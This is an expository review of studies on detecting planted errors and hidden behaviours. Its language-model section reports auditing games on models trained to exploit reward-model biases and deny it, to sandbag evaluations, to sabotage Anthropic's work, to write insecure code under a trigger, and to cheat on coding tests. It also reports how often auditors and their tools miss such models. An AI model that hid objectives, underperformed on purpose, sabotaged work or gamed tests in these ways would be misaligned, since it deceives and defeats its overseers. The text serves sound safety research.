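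People also need to see the right examples. The husky students had only ten photographs, but two were mistakes that directly contrasted the animal with the snow. An auditor might not see such useful examples. If a hospital tag appears on one X-ray in ten and the auditor opens five at random, the chance that none of them has a tag is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20 X-rays, it is still 12%.

Even a heat map of a tagged X-ray may not reveal the bug. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for the class that goes with the tag, because a map for another class explains a different output. An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pair that image with that class.

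What people are asked to do also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues asked students how the model told the animals apart, which invites them to look for a shortcut. Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes that included color. Neither study told people what the bug was, but both directed their attention to what the model was using. Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose patients, which didn't require them to work out what the model had learned.

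Subject knowledge helps people judge whether a highlighted feature makes sense; for example, everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants in the 2020 study could rely on predicted labels because they could recognize dogs, and that people might behave differently on an unfamiliar task. The clinicians had plenty of medical knowledge, but to interpret the heat maps they also needed to know that a model can detect a patient's age from an X-ray and misuse it. The students in the husky study had studied machine learning, so they had probably seen this kind of shortcut before.

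Finally, an explanation can add little if people would do well without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares tasks by how much explanations can improve on what people do unaided. Explanations reliably improved judgments about deception, which people made poorly without help. In Sixt and colleagues' study, by contrast, people using the grid already gave 81% correct answers, which left less room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing some people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what those people miss.

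## Can investigators find behaviours planted in language models?

Investigators find many of the behaviours planted in language models, but their success depends heavily on how researchers trained the model. Some investigators have also reported planted behaviours in models that had none. Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have an undesirable objective or behaviour and another team has to find it without knowing what it is.

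The games also test interpretability tools, which are methods for reading or altering a model's internal activity. Researchers give a tool to some investigators and compare their success rate with that of investigators without it. If the rate is no higher with the tool, the investigators didn't learn anything they needed from it, even if its output looks plausible.

These investigators have several advantages over the people in the image-classifier studies. Most are researchers or AI systems set up for the job, and they can try their own test questions, sometimes for days. They also know that something may be wrong, whereas participants in the blinded dog-breed study were not warned about spurious signals. But investigators have to search much more widely. Someone looking at a heat map has to work out which part of a picture matters, while an investigator has to consider any behaviour on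 any subject, including behaviours that appear only with certain users.

### A model that chased high scores

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed auditing games as a check on real audits. They planted in a language model the aim of exploiting the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses during training. For example, if a reward model favored answers that end with a proverb, a language model could earn high scores by adding proverbs, whether or not its answers were good. The researchers also trained the model not to admit its aim.

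*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the aim. Inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder was one of the techniques that led teams to it, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). These features can show an investigator which topics are active in a model while it answers an ordinary question.

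An auditor could identify many of a model's odd habits without finding such an aim, which would explain them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned. They used it on a copy of this model that another group had built on Llama 3.3, an open model. With the add-on, the copy described 16 of 52 behaviors that exploit reward-model biases, compared with two without it, but it never described trying to get high scores.

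Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and they can't play again once they know the answer. AI investigators can start over as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI investigator played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data, and found the aim in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another AI process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

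The interpretability tools and the data search were key to those wins. But the researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator, so it may achieve less than 42% on a new model. An outside auditor also may not have the training data to search.

### AuditBench: 14 behaviors in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets using 14 behaviors, including flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behavior in some models by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the behavior had appeared, and in others by training them on example conversations. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior and training methods.

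The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with a list of ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The investigator tried each target 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
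|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

*Selected results from AuditBench.*

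In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results to the investigator. Steering toward honesty changes the target's internal activity by adding a pattern that researchers have associated with honest answers.

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On those targets, the five tools that used the model's internals averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they scored about 4 points lower than chat alone.

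The way a model had learned its behavior affected the investigator's success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest targets and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest targets had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Text completion with a helper reached at least 82.6% on models that had learned from documents, perhaps because a model continuing raw text produces something like those documents. On the hardest targets, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

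Newer tools show a similar pattern. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes one that improved results greatly on the AuditBench models trained on documents but hardly at all on those trained on conversations. Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate for their add-on across all 56 models, against 53% for the next-best method. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the add-on's lead may be only one percentage point.

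### When the evidence is there but the answer isn't

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence without making the investigator more successful, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". With text completion, for example, the success rate was 23 points higher when a helper model wrote varied prompts, even though the technique was the same. Without the helper, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

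Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. After reading Petri's results, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, which made it better at finding some behaviors and worse at others. It identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

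Even without distractions, the investigator often failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating.

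The clue worked better with a model that was skeptical of AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed that behavior in only one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With the sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features about AI governance, asked about AI policy and found the behavior in eight. Here the topic almost gave away the answer, whereas someone who knows that a model is thinking about programming problems still has to guess what it does wrong. (Text completion with a helper did better still, at 15 of 16.)

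In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with behaviors that nobody had planted. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games didn't help AI predictors judge whether changes such as renaming two values in a program would alter a model's behavior. The model Gemma 3 misread one short program in 26 of 30 responses when the program named two values "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

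One was the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers proposed to change and the behaviour they were studying. But when the change did alter the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to infer cause and effect from two topics appearing near each other, much as Sixt and colleagues' participants had to guess why a method had highlighted a whole animal.

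### Equally strong behaviors can be unequally visible

Training methods may have produced such different results because a behaviour should be easier to find when a model displays it more often. Szablewski and colleagues tried to rule this out. They used seven methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The success of interpretability tools still varied widely between methods. It was often lowest when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data instead of adding it afterwards. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the target model was trained.

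How easily a planted behaviour can be found also depends on the kind of behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answer medical questions. The models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor first saw ten answers affected by the bias and then questioned the model, with or without interpretability tools. Across 163 models, the auditor was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. All three interpretability tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering toward honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

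Much of the difference seems to come from the models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on any chain of thought. Some of the chains of thought that the models produced gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for the answer. The more often a model's chains did this, the better the auditor performed without interpretability tools (a correlation of 0.79). So an auditor who relies on conversation may find mostly the biases that already appear in a model's written reasoning.

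Other behaviours appear only when the right prompt triggers them. The AuditBench investigator rarely discovered the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers through chat, and no interpretability tool helped. On two of these models, the investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had them write messages as if they were the user, because some of the invented users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know the trigger, though the researchers have yet to compare this with other auditing methods.

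### Accusing clean models

All 56 AuditBench models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't show how often auditors would report one in a model that had none. Baker's 38% in 1979 had the same limitation. The ten guesses make this worse, because a run could count as a success even if nine of them were wrong. Auditors look worse in studies that include models without planted behaviors.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which human auditors tried to identify which models were deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. The opposing team gave the clean models harmless oddities to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of five models correctly. They caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and accused all three clean ones.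 With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

An AI auditor in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) also raised many false alarms. The planted model wrote insecure code when it seemed to be working alongside other AI agents. After examining samples of output, the auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on this model and in nine of ten on a clean one. It named the right trigger in nine runs on the planted model and in none on the clean one. If we add 0.5 to each count to avoid rates of 0% and 100%, d' is about 0.6 for the yes-or-no answers and 2.8 for naming the trigger.

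Right-reason scoring makes an almost useless test impressive here. But a real auditor doesn't know which trigger is the right one, and a wrong explanation of a clean model may sound just as convincing. The auditor would have to check whether the named trigger changes the model's behaviour, much as Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto X-rays to confirm their planted bug. The comparison involved only one model with a planted behaviour and one clean model, so the results may not hold for others.

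In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 36% of harmless models, often because it mistook the effects of narrow training for a planted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on also raised false alarms. When they applied it to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, it tended to report some of them anyway. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that did deliberately underperform, and in 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't.

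### A person working with an AI

The best result on both kinds of mistake comes from Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two clean versions. An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, a job they also do in Anthropic's real audits.

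The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The AI agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of them. The agent had usually recognized sabotage in individual conversations, but its summaries of thousands of conversations omitted this evidence, partly because even the clean models sometimes misbehaved. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behavior. When one of the clean models gave a false report, the researcher looked for other clear examples of sabotage, found none, and kept the estimated chance that it was a saboteur below 50%.

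The experiment shows what a person added to the AI agent's work, but it can't show how much the agent helped the person, because nobody audited the models without it. It also had only one human auditor. The difference from the 240 person-hours in Taylor and colleagues' game is probably due more to the targets than to the auditors. Taylor and colleagues' opponents had designed both the guilty and the clean models to mislead, whereas Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models had not been trained to evade an audit, and the reasoning of one included a written plan to sabotage Anthropic.

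## Does a warning change what people find?

The auditors in the sandbagging game knew that some of their models might be underperforming on purpose. Most people who read an AI explanation get no such warning, or only a line of small print. If a warning changes what readers notice, results from warned readers won't apply to everyone else.

Warnings also differ in how much they give away. A researcher using the jacket explanation could choose any of four degrees:

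| Degree of warning | What the shopper hears beforehand | Readers in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about errors | Baker's students in 1979, on their first reading |
| Errors are possible | "This assistant can make mistakes" | People who use a chatbot with a disclaimer |
| This set contains errors | "Some of these explanations are wrong" | The children whom Markman warned in follow-up studies |
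| The kind of error | "Some of them take a percentage of the wrong amount" | Glenberg's students, who knew to look for contradictions |

Even without a warning, a test may not measure spontaneous detection, because its questions can prompt people to look for errors. Park and colleagues asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and the English pupils had to rate every answer the robot gave. Hit rates from such tests measure what people find when asked, which may be far more than they would notice on their own. In Baker's 1979 study, students noticed most of the problems they reported only after Baker told them to look.

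### A warning that made no difference

Baker and Anderson tested a warning directly in 1981 and studied detection without asking readers about it. Ninety undergraduates read passages on world history at computer terminals, one sentence at a time. They pressed keys to move on or go back, and the computer recorded how long they spent on each sentence.

Each student read three passages, one with a false main idea in its middle paragraph, one with a false detail, and one with no planted error. One paragraph, for instance, began with the claim that early Moslem society was poor, then described its control of the trade routes, successful industries and flourishing agriculture. In the version with a false detail, the government owned the textile industry, although the previous sentence described all industries as privately owned.

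All the students expected questions on the content. Half also read that some paragraphs contained conflicting sentences, that they should make a mental note of any conflict, and that questions about the conflicts would follow. This is the fourth degree of warning because it defines the error to look for.

The warning had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Warned students didn't spend longer on the passages, look back more often or notice more of the contradictions. Students as a whole did react to the errors, spending an average of 10.7 seconds on the sentence after a false main idea, compared with 7.4 seconds on the same sentence in a sound passage. After reading that sentence, 31% went straight back to the one before, compared with 7.5% when the main idea was consistent.

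At the end, the computer told everyone that some passages had contained inconsistencies, showed the paragraphs again and asked for the number of the faulty sentence. Students located 66% of the false main ideas and 62% of the false details, and correctly identified 68% of the error-free paragraphs. Nearly two-thirds of those who located an error said they had noticed it on first reading, so students noticed roughly 40% of the planted contradictions at the time, compared with under 10% in 1979. The difference may be because reading one sentence at a time slows people down, and because the earlier passages also contained ambiguous references and connecting words that didn't fit.

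Baker and Anderson suggest that the warning had no effect because everyone was already reading carefully for the coming test questions. They also conclude that readers seem to check a text for consistency spontaneously. "Spontaneously" is too strong, because these students were studying for a test. After each passage, they also answered questions about the facts the researchers had altered, and one of the options was that the paragraph didn't provide an answer. These questions could have made an unwarned student suspicious by the second passage.

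The experiment was also too small to reliably show a modest benefit from the warning. With 45 students in each group and two flawed passages per student, it had only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result if the warning raised detection by 10 percentage points.

A follow-up with 36 students shows a different risk, that readers will find fault with sound text. These students knew that a contradiction could involve either a main idea or a detail, and they had to underline the faulty words and explain the problem. They located 74% of the false main ideas and 61% of the false details, much like the first group. But they also found fault with 73% of the sound paragraphs, compared with 32% in the main experiment. Some objected, for example, that Moslem society had no serfs. The two groups came from different universities, and Baker and Anderson suspect that having to write explanations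 made the second group stricter.

### Warnings that helped

Some warnings seem to work. Park and colleagues' AI judge caught far more omissions once it had definitions of the three kinds of error, and it didn't flag sound chains more often. The people estimating apartment prices corrected the model much better once a red message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Each of these warnings gave people information they lacked, a definition in one case and an overlooked detail in the other. College students already know that two sentences shouldn't contradict each other, so a warning could only prompt them to read carefully, which they were already doing. This is a guess from three quite different experiments, but it would also explain why general information about spurious signals made participants in the 2022 dog-breed study stricter without making them better at telling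 the models apart.

### Experts who weren't expecting planted errors

Peer reviewers look for errors as part of the job, but they don't expect an editor to have planted any. In a 1998 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses.

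One group of reviewers received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know they were in a study. Another group knew but otherwise had the same instructions. The trial found no significant differences in performance between any of its groups, so there is no sign that knowing about the study made reviewers more alert. However, the published abstract gives one average for these two groups combined (1.9), which could hide a small difference.

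Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested whether training could improve reviewers' work. About 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* agreed to assess three papers over several months. Each paper was a published trial to which the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

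On the first paper, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. One group then attended a day-long workshop on assessing trials, another received self-teaching materials, and a third got no training.

| Training | Major errors found in second paper | Major errors found in third paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |

*Average number found, out of nine, in the trial by Schroter and colleagues.*

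Trained reviewers found about one more error in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. On the third paper, about six months after the training, the advantage was smaller and no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' starting scores and for multiple comparisons. Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

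The trained reviewers also recommended rejecting the second paper more often (92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group, compared with 76% of the untrained group). Papers this bad should be rejected, but the trial included no sound papers, so it can't show how much training made reviewers more discerning and how much it made them harsher. Godlee's trial has the same limitation.

Some reviewers may have reported few errors because they stopped once they had enough to reject the paper, not because they missed the rest. But that can't explain every low count. *What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a fuller analysis of the errors, reports that reviewers who didn't reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject the paper reported that the trial had assigned patients to treatments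 in a biased way, compared with more than 60% of those who rejected it.

A few reviewers got an accidental warning when they searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some assumed the papers must therefore be good, while others realized someone had corrupted them and looked harder.

### Why people miss rare errors

The *BMJ*'s reviewers may have struggled partly because they don't normally see papers with nine major errors. People tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, after a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in that study rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

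One leading account is that two of a searcher's thresholds can shift when targets are rare. The searcher may need more evidence to call something a target and may give up after less searching. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people adapt to rare targets by answering faster, and argued that their misses are easy to reduce.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion (c) was higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their ability to distinguish targets, measured as sensitivity (d'), showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

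The shift was greater when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Readers of AI explanations seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected. They also follow an argument rather than search a picture, and we can't tell from these experiments how much that matters.

The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing one of the added cases as a test. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

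| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory session | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

*Results from Evans and colleagues, with d' and c calculated from them.*

All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed at work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Much of the improvement came from the readers' lower criterion, meaning that they were more willing to report cancer. The rise in d', which measures how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases, could be chance with so few cases.

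But the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were taking part in a test. Evans and colleagues think the rarity of cancer in the clinic better explains the difference, since people should try at least as hard for patients who seem real, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A planted-error test in which half the explanations are wrong will probably also make readers look much better at finding errors than they are in their everyday work.

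### False threats in real luggage

Real threats are rare in passengers' bags, so many airports plant images of them. The system, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) write in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this makes threats seem less rare, gives screeners regular feedback and measures their performance. Under European Union rules, many airports must retrain screeners whose hit rate falls too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

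At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the false threats. That figure may overstate their skill, because a screener could score well by learning to spot the fakes. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged 34% to be visibly faulty or to show an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Planted errors in text could also be recognizable as fakes if, say, an altered sentence doesn't match the style of the sentences around it.

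Planted targets can help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. False alarms stayed very rare.

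In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra displays had contained it. If the same is true of explanations, planting contradictions would help people catch contradictions but do little to help them catch omissions, which the readers in Park and colleagues' study caught least often.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe's group to help people miss fewer rare targets, including having them search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only method that helped was giving people short periods of searching with frequent targets and feedback, but this also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases raised sensitivity no more than having two people check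 each image.

### "Maddox can make mistakes"

People who use AI most often see the second degree of warning, a standing notice that the system can be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues tested one in fall 2025 with 270 seventh-graders at a Tokyo school, 252 of whom were present for the study. The students practiced systems of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox named Maddox gave hints and feedback.

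Pupils saw a message each of the three times the program introduced a new method. In each of seven classes, twelve pupils chosen at random were told that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance. The others were told only to read Maddox's messages carefully. This is a good control because it also reminded pupils to pay attention, without giving them a reason to doubt Maddox.

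Pupils who were warned about Maddox asked Maddox for more hints than the other pupils did, an average of 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. The two groups didn't differ significantly in error rate or time spent on each step. The researchers suggest that the warned pupils may have doubted a hint and asked for another to clarify it, or become less sure of their own work.

The experiment can't show whether the notice helps anyone catch an error, because the researchers wrote all the hints in advance and made sure they were correct. Pupils had no way to mark a hint as wrong, so the study couldn't measure false alarms either. It also has no results for learning, because canceled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test.

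Nagashima and colleagues say that earlier work had not tested such simple notices in real classrooms. Li and colleagues' chatbot, which did make errors, expressed doubt in every reply, and learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers. This signal was stronger and more persistent than a notice on an introductory page, so the result may overstate the effect of an ordinary disclaimer.

### Telling better detection from more complaints

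A proper test of a disclaimer would vary two things independently, whether readers get the warning and whether the explanation contains an error. Suppose that unwarned readers flag 40% of flawed explanations and warned readers flag 60%. Only their responses to the sound explanations would show whether detection had improved:

| Readers | Flawed explanations flagged | Sound explanations flagged | d' | c |
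|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Warned, if detection improves | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Warned, if they only complain more | 60% | 22% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

*Invented figures for two possible effects of a warning.*

Baker and Anderson included passages without errors for both groups, but they had too few students and told everyone about the errors before asking for the faulty sentence. To keep one group unwarned, researchers would need to let people object without asking a question that suggests they should. An optional button for reporting problems would work if it looked the same for everyone. Paying for reports, as Li and colleagues did in the statistics course, would itself prompt people to look for problems. Researchers could also measure reading times and looking back, as was done in 1981.

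It would be safest to use only the first explanation each person reads, because catching one error warns them that there may be others. With one explanation per person and the rates in the table, researchers would need about 280 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d' from 1.0 to 1.5. Testing all four degrees of warning, each with flawed and sound explanations, takes eight groups, or about 2,200 people. That is large but not unrealistic, since Park and colleagues recruited 800 for a similar one-explanation design.

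Researchers could then ask readers directly about errors, after their chance to object had passed. The difference between what readers object to on their own and what they report when asked would show how much of what people find depends on being asked.

### Planting errors without telling people

Researchers can't study unwarned readers without withholding something from them, and a consent form that mentions inaccurate information is already a warning of the second degree. Evans and colleagues separated the consent from the test. The radiologists agreed in writing to take part, and the hospital's review board approved the study. The test cases then arrived so slowly, about eight per radiologist over nine months, that no one could tell which cases were part of the test.

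The researchers also made sure the planted cases couldn't affect anyone's care. They gave the mammograms invented names and identity numbers and kept them out of the official reporting process. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test.

A workplace test that plants errors in an AI system's explanations would need similar protection. If the explanation concerns a drug dose, it isn't enough to tell the clinicians who object that the error was planted. Those who miss the error won't object and may act on it, so the safeguard has to keep the dose from being given.

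Less dangerous tests still take up people's time. The uninformed group in Godlee's study reviewed a doctored paper believing that the journal needed their opinion. Schroter and colleagues asked for consent first and got it from about half the reviewers they considered, so their results may reflect unusually willing people.

Debriefing, in which researchers explain a study to participants afterwards, matters more when participants have learned something false from the study. A reader who missed a planted error may still believe it afterwards. A general statement that some of the material was wrong would not tell that reader which parts, and might also make them doubt the parts that were right. Researchers should therefore point out each planted error and give the correct version.

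Participants talk to each other, so one debriefed class can warn the next. Researchers could delay debriefing until everyone at a school or hospital has finished, but a student with an exam on the same topic next week needs the correction sooner.

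## What does a caught or missed error show about understanding?

A planted-error test records whether a reader reported a flaw. To infer understanding from this, researchers must assume that people who understood the explanation would report the flaw and people who didn't would not. Both assumptions can fail, since a shopper who understands sales tax may correct step 3 of the jacket explanation mentally without reporting the error, and one who doesn't may object to that step because it sounds odd.

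### What a miss shows

Winograd and Johnston wanted to learn whether poor readers notice more errors if they first think about a story's setting, but they devoted much of their 1980 report to doubts about the method.

The researchers asked 20 sixth-graders to act as consultants on stories supposedly written by other sixth-graders. Each child read four ten-sentence stories, two about a circus and two about a church. The eighth sentence of each story didn't fit the rest. In one church story, a man is speaking to a restless congregation when a batter hits a home run and everyone cheers. After each story, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions until the child mentioned the error.

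| When the child mentioned the error | Errors, out of 80 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 33 | 41% |
| "Any comments?" | 15 | 60% |
| Two more general questions | 5 | 66% |
| "Did everything make sense?" | 5 | 73% |
| Four more questions, such as "Does everything sound all right?" | 1 | 74% |
| "Are there any sentences that don't fit?" | 5 | 80% |
| Never | 16 | – |

*Results from Winograd and Johnston.*

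The same children detected between 41% and 80% of the errors, depending on which question we count. When asked about sentences that don't fit, children reported five of the 21 errors they had not yet mentioned. Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether the children had noticed those errors earlier and kept quiet, or whether the question made them think back over the story.

One planted error was barely an error. In the odd sentence of the other church story, a teacher tells the children to put their toys away. Some children apparently assumed that the teacher was at Sunday school, in which case the sentence makes sense.

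The researchers' help made poor readers more likely to miss the error in the Sunday-school story. Before half of the stories, children looked at a picture of a church or circus and described what they might see there. Scores ran from 1 for mentioning the error immediately to 12 for never mentioning it. On the Sunday-school story, poor readers averaged 4.8 without this preparation and 11.6 with it. Each group had only a handful of children, but the reversal makes sense because thinking about churches gave them a way to make the sentence fit.

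Winograd and Johnston list twelve reasons other than poor monitoring why a reader might not report an error. Many come from Markman's and Baker's studies. The table groups these reasons and adds reading for the gist, which Winograd and Johnston discuss separately.

| Why the reader says nothing | Example with the jacket | Does it show poor understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity toward the writer | Takes the $8 for a slip, or expects a later line to fix it | Not by itself |
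| Repair by inference | Supposes that a special rule makes the full price taxable | No |
| Reading for the gist | Wants a rough price, and $68 is close enough | Not for that purpose |
| Reluctance to criticize | Notices the error but doesn't want to seem fussy | No |
| Missing knowledge, memory or logic | Doesn't know what the tax applies to | Yes |

Most of the twelve reasons apply to adults reading AI explanations. Missing knowledge is the obvious danger for learners, and it can combine with charity, as when beginners in statistics assumed that the chatbot knew better. Two of the reasons matter less for adults: children may accept strange statements because so much of what they read is unbelievable, and the youngest may lack the logic to see a conflict.

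People can notice a problem with a model without acting on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes, along with a tool for explaining it. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants found this fault. Participants leaned toward deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it.

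Some misses are harder to explain. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, asked trivia questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Noah took the animals in the Bible, so the right response was that the question can't be answered. Participants could always choose that option, and the instructions said that some questions were impossible.

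In an experiment with 200 people, participants answered 54% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. The researchers then asked them directly for each correct name, such as who took the animals on the Ark. When the analysis included only the names that participants could supply, the figure was still 52%.

A rough estimate from these figures suggests that a miss reveals little about whether the person knew the right name. People couldn't supply the name for about 27% of the questions. If they missed 52% of the errors when they knew the name and 54% overall, they must have missed about 59% when they didn't know it. So they didn't know the name in about 30% of the misses, hardly more than the 27% we would expect if misses had nothing to do with knowledge.

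Politeness doesn't explain many of the missed errors either. In another experiment, some students won or lost 30 cents on each answer, so anyone who noticed "Moses" but answered the intended question would have lost money. These students still missed 40% of the errors, compared with 48% for students without the incentive. One leading explanation is that people match only part of a sentence to what they know. Moses is a biblical figure, so the question seems right. Earlier researchers found that nobody was fooled when the question named Nixon instead.

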